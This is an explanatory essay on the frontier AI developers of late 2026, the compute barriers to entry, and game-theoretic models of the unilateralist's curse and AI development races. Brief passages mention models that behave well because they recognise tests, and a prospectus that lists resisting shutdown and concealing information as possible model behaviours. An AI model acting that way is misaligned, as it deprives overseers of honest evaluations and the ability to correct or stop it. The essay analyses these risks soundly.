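# Who builds advanced AI, and whether malicious or careless developers make catastrophe more likely

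## Who builds advanced AI, and how could a builder cause a catastrophe?

A small number of organisations build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable general-purpose systems, which can write software, analyse documents and operate a computer rather than perform one fixed task. Developers in China and Europe are some months behind. Far more people use what these organisations release, and some of them copy and alter it. Many researchers, and some of the companies' own leaders, think such systems could one day cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how much the danger depends on who builds them. The builder's character matters a great deal if the main threat is a malicious or reckless developer, but it matters much less if competition makes everyone less careful, or if nobody yet knows how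 to make such a system safe.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or an irreversible seizure of power. Fraud, lost jobs and ordinary accidents are not included, however serious. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, which may do exactly what its user asks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that does not do so is misaligned, and can cause damage that no person wanted.

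### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, developers feed the network large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct the network's mistakes. Even the developers poorly understand how the resulting model works inside, so they have to test it to find out what they have made.

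Developers begin by buying computing power, or "compute", well before any training. Compute includes specialised chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity to run them. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Top executives and the board make this decision, which binds the company for years. When its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion.

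Researchers then collect data and run the initial training, in which the network learns general patterns of language, images and computer code. A later phase, post-training, refines the model for particular tasks and shapes its behaviour, such as which requests it refuses. Much of the practical work of alignment happens in this phase. Research staff choose the data and decide which behaviour training rewards, so a fairly small technical group has a large influence on how the finished system acts.

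Developers next test whether the model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These policies describe which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Outside testers sometimes take part, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn these practices into law, but the developer still usually sets the capability thresholds and judges whether the model has crossed them.

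Companies often use a model internally before they release it to the public. Staff use it to write software and to help build its successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. Companies do not always check a model's safety before staff start using it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine leading developers, recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, it deploys a model widely among its staff.

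The last step is release. A developer can keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers and let customers send requests, in which case it can watch for abuse, change the model or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot recall.

Companies differ in who can block a release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the leadership can override it. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal notes that public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. At each company,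 at most a few dozen people have final authority within the company.

### Who can do what at the end of 2026

| Group | Members | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US companies | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Train the most capable models, use them before anyone else, decide who gets access | Money, chips, their own policies, a few laws |
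| Developers some months behind | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China; Mistral in France | Train strong models of their own and, in many cases, publish the weights | Chips above all |
| People who modify open-weight models | Anyone with the skill and some hardware | Retrain a model, remove its safeguards, run it where nobody monitors it | The ability of the model they start from |
| Ordinary users | Almost a billion people by late 2025 | Ask a hosted model for help | The developer's safeguards and monitoring |

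The most obvious reason the first group is small is money. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, staff and compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI to show that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

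Yet the final training run takes up only a small part of the budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs for the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data (training material produced by AI models). Budgets have grown a great deal since. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least two thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use rather than to serving customers.

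A newcomer would also need somewhere to put the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion before it opens. The scale needed to compete keeps growing, since the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Few firms can supply this much capacity, and several of them would be the newcomer's competitors. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and make rival ones.

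China shows how much chips alone matter. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of a data centre that the Chinese technology company Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and cost $6.4 billion (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*). Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million and cost $35.8 billion (Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*).

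These figures are estimates. Epoch's analysts measured the cooling equipment at Horinger in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate the site's electrical power and then its number of chips. Their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Errors of that size at both sites, in opposite directions, would still leave Colossus 2 about seven times as large. China has a larger site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may use. It has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s (Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*), about 11% of Colossus 2's capacity.

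Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* concludes from Epoch AI's study that Chinese developers are held back by a lack of chips, not electricity. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, admitted in September 2026 that the company cannot make enough chips even for its customers in China (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). One bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's usable supply of it in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

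Chinese developers are close behind American ones despite these barriers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six and a half months (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*). The institute gives part of the credit to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI's budget suggests another reason. Epoch AI reasons that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the price. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, by about four months on one general index (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)). The barriers therefore limit how many organisations are at the very front on a given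 day much more than they limit how many can match today's best models a year from now.

### Three routes to disaster, and a fourth possibility

A builder might want to do harm, or might want power that nobody else could check. People who seek mass death for its own sake are rare, but they exist. In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world, released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) opens its account of malicious use with this attack. Such a cult could hardly afford a frontier data centre. The companies and states that can afford one would gain more from ruling the world than from destroying it, so power is the more plausible bad motive for a frontier developer. Amodei argues that AI could confer enormous power very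 suddenly while bypassing democratic oversight, and warns of "a surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors". This worry applies to any organisation that controls such a system, including Amodei's own.

A builder can also mean well and be careless. Its staff might skip a test, guard the weights badly or ignore a colleague's warning. Nobody at the Chernobyl nuclear plant wanted the reactor to explode in 1986. A careless builder, unlike a malicious one, has a self-interested reason to improve its procedures, because an accident would harm it too.

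Competition can also lead a careful builder to take fewer precautions than it would like, because a rival would profit from the delay. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI developers to slow the pace at which they release new capabilities. Ten days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5 (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing*). The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) described the release as a move to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained with GPT-6 Astra. A quick release is not necessarily unsafe, and in November Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over training and deployment and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). However, Anthropic had told investors that frequent releases are inherent to staying at the frontier.

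A careless developer and one under competitive pressure can look the same from outside, since both cut corners. They differ in how they would behave without rivals. The pressured developer would slow down, while the careless one would go on cutting corners and needs better habits or better managers. Replacing the pressured developer's managers with more conscientious people might change very little, because the new managers would face the same rivals.

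Even a careful developer that nobody interferes with might fail, because alignment may be an unsolved problem. Such a developer could do everything that current knowledge recommends and still lose control of its system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some grounds for this fear. It reports that good results in tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A developer could run every test honestly, see good behaviour each time because the model had recognised the tests, and release a dangerous system in good faith.

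It is uncertain how near this danger is. The same report, which used evidence from before December 2025, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. By June 2026 Amodei thought that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far off. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and NDTV Profit reports that the prospectus lists resisting shutdown and concealing information as possible behaviours of the company's models. If careful work can fail in this way, a builder's character still matters, but mainly because it affects how willing the builder is to wait.

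Much of this division comes from Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, who in 2023 sorted the catastrophic risks of AI into four sources. Malicious use is the intentional source, in which people use AI to cause large-scale harm. The AI race is structural, since competitive pressure leads companies and states to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risk is accidental and arises from the complexity of AI and of the institutions that develop it. Rogue AIs are an internal risk, because the danger comes from the difficulty of controlling a technology more intelligent than its makers.

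Their categories match the routes above closely but not exactly. Malicious use, as they define it, can involve anyone with access to a powerful system, including a terrorist who has never trained a model, so it is broader than a builder with harmful aims. The race they describe involves armies as well as companies.

They distinguished these risks to find remedies for each. To counter malicious use, they proposed stronger biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. For the AI race, they wanted safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. To prevent organisational accidents, they recommended audits, several layers of defence and better information security. They considered rogue AIs a more technical problem than the others and mainly suggested directions for research.

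## Is one reckless actor enough?

One reckless developer among ten careful ones could determine the outcome or hardly matter, depending on whether anyone else can stop it or repair the damage. If nobody can, having many developers is dangerous in itself, even if all of them are careful and well-intentioned.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, used a simple model to explain why one actor can be enough to cause harm. Each member of a group can act alone to take a step that would affect everyone. All of them care only about the common good, but they cannot be sure whether the step would do good or harm. Each estimates its net benefit and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, most members will probably see this, but it will still be taken if even one misjudges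 it, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who does. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but there were hardly any there until 1859, when a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England. He thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. One actor can also reveal a secret. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the magazine was wrong to publish it.

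The calculation is short. Call the true value of the step V, which is negative if the step does harm. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error. An actor goes ahead by mistake when the error is large enough to push the estimate above zero, and p is the chance of that. The chance that the actor holds back is 1 − p. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that all N actors hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

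1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so one unit is roughly the size of a typical error. If the true value of the step is −1, an actor goes ahead only if it overestimates that value by more than one unit, so p is about 16%.

| Number of actors | Chance that someone acts, true value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
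| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 90% | 13% |

The curse is therefore weak when a step is obviously terrible and strong when the harm is hard to see, as it tends to be with catastrophic risks. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. Better evidence would weaken the curse. If better tests halved the typical error, a step at −1 would in effect become a step at −2, and the chance that one of ten actors takes it would fall from 82% to 21%.

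The actors in this model are neither selfish nor biased. The average of their estimates is accurate, and more so in larger groups. But the most optimistic actor decides what happens, and the highest estimate gets further from the truth as the group grows. In auctions this problem is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Real developers also stand to profit from going ahead, which may bias their judgement. If five actors all overrate a step by half a unit, the chance that someone takes it rises from 58% to 84%.

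The table also assumes that the actors' errors are independent. AI developers read much of the same research and use similar tests, so they may well make the same mistakes. If their errors are identical, either all of them misjudge the step or none does, and the chance stays at 16% however many there are. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two actors' errors, the chance for ten actors is about 54%. But shared errors are harder to catch, because a developer making the same mistake as the others can't point it out to them.

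AI could make this worse, because developers who ask AI models to help them assess a risk could end up with the same blind spots even if they never speak to each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that three supposedly independent AI systems failed at forecasting in the same ways.

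### How one developer's conduct becomes everyone's risk

The formula applies only when one actor is enough to cause the harm. Suppose nine careful developers each have a 1% chance of making a disastrous mistake, and a tenth, reckless developer has a 50% chance. The overall danger depends on how their mistakes combine.

If any single mistake causes a catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is 54%. Without the reckless developer it would be under 9%, so the nine careful developers can make the world only slightly safer by being even more careful.

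Suppose instead that only the first developer to succeed matters, because its system settles what happens afterwards. If all ten are equally likely to come first, the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. But the reckless developer may be faster because it cuts corners, and if it comes first half the time, the chance is about 25%. Models of development races start from this situation and predict how much care each team will choose to give up.

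Risks can also accumulate while other people defend against them, so that one developer's mistake does limited damage and only several together overwhelm the defence. If a catastrophe takes two mistakes, the chance of one is about 4.5%, and the reckless developer cannot cause it alone.

Releasing the weights of a dangerous model is the clearest case in which one reckless actor is enough, because nobody can recall them, and publishing a dangerous technique is similar. A developer who holds back can only buy time, since open-weight models are just months behind closed ones. The gap was four to seven months in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Running a misaligned system capable of taking control would also need only one developer, who might not have to release it.

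Most product decisions are different because the harm grows with the number of users and somebody can usually intervene. If a company sells a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, the harm may be serious, but the company can correct the chatbot, regulators can fine the company and customers can leave. Many such decisions could still cause a catastrophe together. AI Safety Fundamentals, a course on AI risk, describes a scenario in which a small share of all businesses use moderately capable, misaligned systems and together cause people to lose control permanently. No single business would be responsible, and one business could not prevent the outcome by being careful.

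The theory that only the winner matters fits a much narrower case, in which the first very capable system gives its owner, or itself, a lead that nobody can overcome. As long as competitors catch up within months, probably no release so far has created such a lead.

People who agree that a release is irreversible can still disagree about whether one actor is enough, because they disagree about defence. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei argued that biology may strongly favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years to roll out. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 25 signatories including Meta and Microsoft, accepts that developers lose control of released weights, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Both could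 be right about different dangers, since a pandemic would leave much less time to respond than a software flaw, which companies can patch in days or weeks. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes specialists as strained but coping when critical vulnerabilities piled up in October 2026.

The same formula applies even when every developer judges the risk correctly. If ten developers each knowingly accept an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance is about 40%. This can happen even if they all agree about the danger, because each considers only its own 5%, so remedies for bad judgement would not help.

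### What well-meaning actors could do about it

For actors who do want to get the decision right, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and suggest several ways to follow it. Under this principle, anyone who cares about the common good and could act alone should become less willing to act, by just enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often.

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning, so that the optimist may learn what the others have noticed. But the actors may not know who else is in the same position, and people who have seen all the same facts often still disagree. Talking can also be dangerous. A scientist who has found out how to make a virus spread through the air cannot ask every colleague for advice without spreading the method.

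An actor who cannot consult anyone can still discount its own estimate of a step's value. It can reason that its decision matters only if nobody else has acted, in which case the others have probably judged the step to be harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate each actor should require before going ahead, assuming that good and bad steps are equally common and that errors in the estimates vary as much as the true values. A lone actor should go ahead on any positive estimate, but each of two actors should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for one above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation in practice, since an actor has to guess how many others there are and can rarely express the value of a decision as a single number.

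*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, takes this reasoning further. Suppose five scientists each privately judge whether publishing a risky paper would be good, and each judgement is right 75% of the time. One scientist thinks it would be good, but the other four haven't published. If they would have published had they agreed, all four must think it would be bad. Given one favourable judgement and four unfavourable ones, the chance that publication is good is under 4%, so the scientist should not publish.

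But if everyone reasons like this, everyone keeps quiet regardless of their impression, and silence no longer indicates what anyone's impression was. In the post's stable solution, scientists with a favourable impression publish only some of the time (about 15% with 15 scientists). A harmful paper then comes out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all of them follow their impressions, but a good paper stays unpublished about 18% of the time. Perfectly rational actors therefore avoid the worst of the curse but still make many mistakes. A majority vote among the same 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

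Voting works well because the median member decides, rather than the most optimistic one. In the earlier example with five actors and a true value of −1, it cuts the chance of a mistake from 58% to 3%. If all five make the same error, the chance is 16% with or without a vote. Actors who cannot hold a vote can try to imagine how one would turn out and act on that result. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this kind of deference as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that members can keep their own opinions as long as they do not act on them alone.

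Scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back risky work. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss whether it was safe. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, where they agreed on guidelines. Some years ago, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers that could help someone make a biological weapon.

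It is hard to say who should vote on a decision about AI. If only the organisations able to build a frontier model had a say, the voters would be more optimistic than the full range of people who had considered the question, because people who thought such models too dangerous to build are less likely to have founded one of these organisations. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem for unilateral decisions in general, and also ask whether everyone affected by a decision should have a vote. But outsiders may lack the information to judge the decision, and sharing that information with them may be unsafe.

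A vote also binds only those who accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, four of which agree to vote on a project to cool the climate while the fifth intends to go ahead regardless. The four might reasonably exclude the fifth from the vote, but that would not stop it. The principle of conformity is a remedy for honest mistakes, and a truly reckless developer would ignore it. AI Safety Fundamentals therefore looks for ways to reduce the number of actors who can take the step, such as mergers, joint projects, or slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Laws can bind unwilling developers too, but national laws may leave the same problem among countries, because the country most willing to allow the step can still do so.

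### Should people defer to the group?

If a step is good, it helps to have many people who can take it, because some of them will probably see its value. If the true value is +1, the chance that ten independent actors all hold back is about one in 100 million. This arithmetic can't show that a particular step is harmful, so someone who expects open-weight models to do much more good than harm can accept it and still want as many developers as possible to release them.

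Bostrom and colleagues start from even odds that the step is harmful, and their advice about thresholds still makes each of four actors much more cautious than one acting alone would be. The advice would weaken if good steps were far more common than bad ones, or if the bad ones did little damage. An argument about a particular AI system therefore needs evidence about that system. Having more developers can make a known danger worse, but it is not evidence that the danger exists.

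A different worry is that dissenters are often right. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, another LessWrong post, adds Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. The post argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a general principle of conformity would hold back progress even more.

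Bostrom and colleagues have several replies. People may remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget the ones who did harm. Excessive respect for authority may also have held people back in the past, making the curse a useful counterweight. That balance may have changed now that scientists win prizes for originality. Or humanity may have been lucky. Its many separate decisions to pursue new knowledge were in a sense one large bet on science, and an unwise bet can still pay off. As for Ellsberg, the vote might have gone the other way if it had included the American public.

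I find the reply about the voters more convincing than the one about luck. Ellsberg's colleagues worked for the government that the papers embarrassed, so they were not neutral judges of the common good. The same applies when an employee thinks an AI company is hiding a danger. The employee's colleagues own shares in the company, so their disapproval is weak evidence that the public would be better off not knowing. Deferring to them would also strengthen an organisation that is already powerful. In their earlier paper, Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this point with a cartel of mafia bosses, which is less dangerous to everyone else if its members struggle to cooperate.

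The kind of act also matters. Other people could examine and reject the argument Galileo published, but they have no such chance when someone releases a dangerous model. One reader replied to the LessWrong post, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". That rule would protect most of the dissent that has served people well while ruling out a release that nobody can reverse. The post accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but argues that people in those areas already understand the dangers and that well-meaning people acting alone cause little of the harm.

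Armstrong offers a way to tell when the benefits of deference outweigh its drawbacks. Society already catches many individual mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to detect them. A single city is also unlikely to start changing the world's climate over everyone else's objections. The curse matters most for rare but extreme dangers, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. In 2016, Armstrong thought that AI did not yet warrant special concern, but that future AI would meet all three conditions.

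Finally, a group can overcorrect by letting every member block a step, because the most pessimistic member then decides. By the same calculation, there is an 82% chance that at least one of ten members wrongly vetoes a step with a true value of +1. Bostrom and colleagues include such cases in the curse, and give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as an example. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) applies the point to censorship. A reviewer who suppresses a post that all the other reviewers think is fine is acting alone, just like an author who publishes against everyone's advice. A reader replied to Davis that the reviewers can take a vote.

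However, a majority vote gives equal weight to wrongly blocking a model and wrongly releasing one, and for the most dangerous AI systems the second mistake may be worse. A developer can release a wrongly blocked model later, but cannot take back weights once it has released them. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority before an irreversible release, though a weaker one if the delay is long and the model would have saved lives in the meantime.

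## Why do rivals take risks that none of them wants?

Developers can take too much risk even if they judge it correctly. When a little less caution improves a team's chance of coming first, every team has a reason to give up some safety. Once they all do, everyone is in more danger and no team is further ahead than before. Economists and AI researchers have studied this problem with small mathematical models. These are useful mainly for finding out which features of a race make it dangerous and which conclusions depend on a particular assumption. They cannot measure how dangerous the real race is, because the researchers choose most of the numbers.

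### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

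A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team gains less by cutting corners on safety when μ is large, because differences in ability then usually decide the race. When μ is small, recklessness can decide it.

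Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single team gains by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to the team, because a success of its own is worth e more than a rival's and the system works with probability s. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

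s = μ/(en)

which gives a disaster risk of

1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, cutting corners does not pay, and every team chooses complete safety.

Take two teams with μ = 1.5 and e = 1. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of building a safe system first. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 56%, while its chance of winning safely rises very slightly, to 50.8%. The rival's chance of winning falls to under 44%, which gives it a reason to cut its own safety. The process stops only when both reach 0.75. Each team still wins half the time, but a quarter of all races end in disaster, so each team's chance of a safe success has fallen to 37.5%, and both would rather have stayed at complete safety.

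Competition causes all of the danger in this model. A team with no rivals would take every precaution, and its system would always work. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that careful work fails because nobody knows how to align the system.

### What teams know about each other

The result changes if each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. A strong team can afford to be careful, while a weak one can win only by gambling. In equilibrium each team chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. As long as μ is no larger than en − e + 1, the risk of disaster is

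1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the runner-up. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ. This is not worth the danger as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk when μ is at least e is

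1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n)

The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could lower it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. Enmity also depends on what the loser of the race can expect, so it need not mean hatred. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model to study prize-sharing, notes that a company may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster simply because coming first is not a great advantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which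 models competing states, similarly finds that if the states are only moderately adversarial, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team without this knowledge has to choose a safety level that suits an average position. A team that knows it is weak will take large risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cannot be very cautious without losing its lead. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% risk of catastrophe.

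*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology may compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but harder if they learn that they are close. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues add that openness can correct a state's false belief that it is behind, which could otherwise lead it into a dangerous race.

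In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers knew almost nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because nobody could tell how hard advanced AI would be to build. Developers can now compare their released systems directly, and the best ones are only months apart. This is closer to the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader has little room for caution, although companies can still hide what they use internally. The 2013 model uses abstract units, so a six-month lead cannot be converted into a level of risk.

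### Everyone matches the most reckless

The teams in the basic race all have the same attitude to risk. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets their attitudes differ and finds that the teams still settle on the same level of safety.

In Polborn's model, each player decides how far to loosen the limits on a technology, such as what an AI system may do without permission. Loosening them past some threshold causes a catastrophe for everyone, but nobody knows where the threshold is. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and looser limits make a player stronger. The threshold is the same for all players, so the danger depends only on the loosest limits any of them sets.

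A player with stricter limits than a rival can therefore relax them to the rival's level without adding any danger. This improves its chance of winning, so any player that values winning at all will do it. How far the group loosens its limits depends on the player most eager to win, because that player has the most to gain from going further. The group gains nothing from the added risk, since each of N players wins with probability 1/N whenever they all have the same limits, strict or loose.

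Players who fear a catastrophe far more than they want to win can still take large risks. Suppose the more eager of two players considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, and the danger grows in proportion to how loose the limits are. If loosening its limits by 10% improves a player's odds against its rival by a third, the two players settle at a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. If the same loosening multiplies the odds by 17, they settle at 42%. These are the safest stable outcomes. Maximum recklessness by both players is also stable, because one player's restraint cannot reduce a danger that the other is already creating.

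On this account, the danger depends heavily on the character of the most reckless developer, but not on that of the others. Making the others somewhat more cautious would not help, because they would still match the most reckless one. Their matching does no further harm in Polborn's model, because all the technologies share one threshold. If each technology could fail separately, every additional developer that lowered its standards would add to the danger.

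Polborn also considers the case where loosening the limits costs money, as investing in a more powerful system would. Players with similar ambitions still choose the same level, but those who care much less about winning, such as a developer content to sell a weaker product, may stay behind the most aggressive player.

### When a worse disaster does not deter

In both models, fear of disaster makes the rivals somewhat more careful. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this fear can stop affecting the decision once a race is under way.

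Two rivals each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI system now or let the other go first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V to whoever deployed it. Otherwise there is a disaster in which each rival loses D. If the winner takes everything, the leader can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower can expect −(1 − π)D, because the disaster harms it even if it doesn't deploy. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both, so going first is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

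Suppose a system is worth 50 to the rival that deploys it first (the leader), costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe, and that each rival would lose 200 in a disaster. The leader can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10, and the follower can expect −40. Both would be better off if neither deployed the system, since each would then get 0, but a rival that expects the other to deploy will try to go first. If the disaster were twice as bad, the leader would expect −50 and the follower −80, so going first would still be better by 30 than letting the other go first.

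Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, a rival prefers leading to following once the system is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 62.5. If D doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower limit stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which rational rivals deploy a system they expect to leave them worse off.

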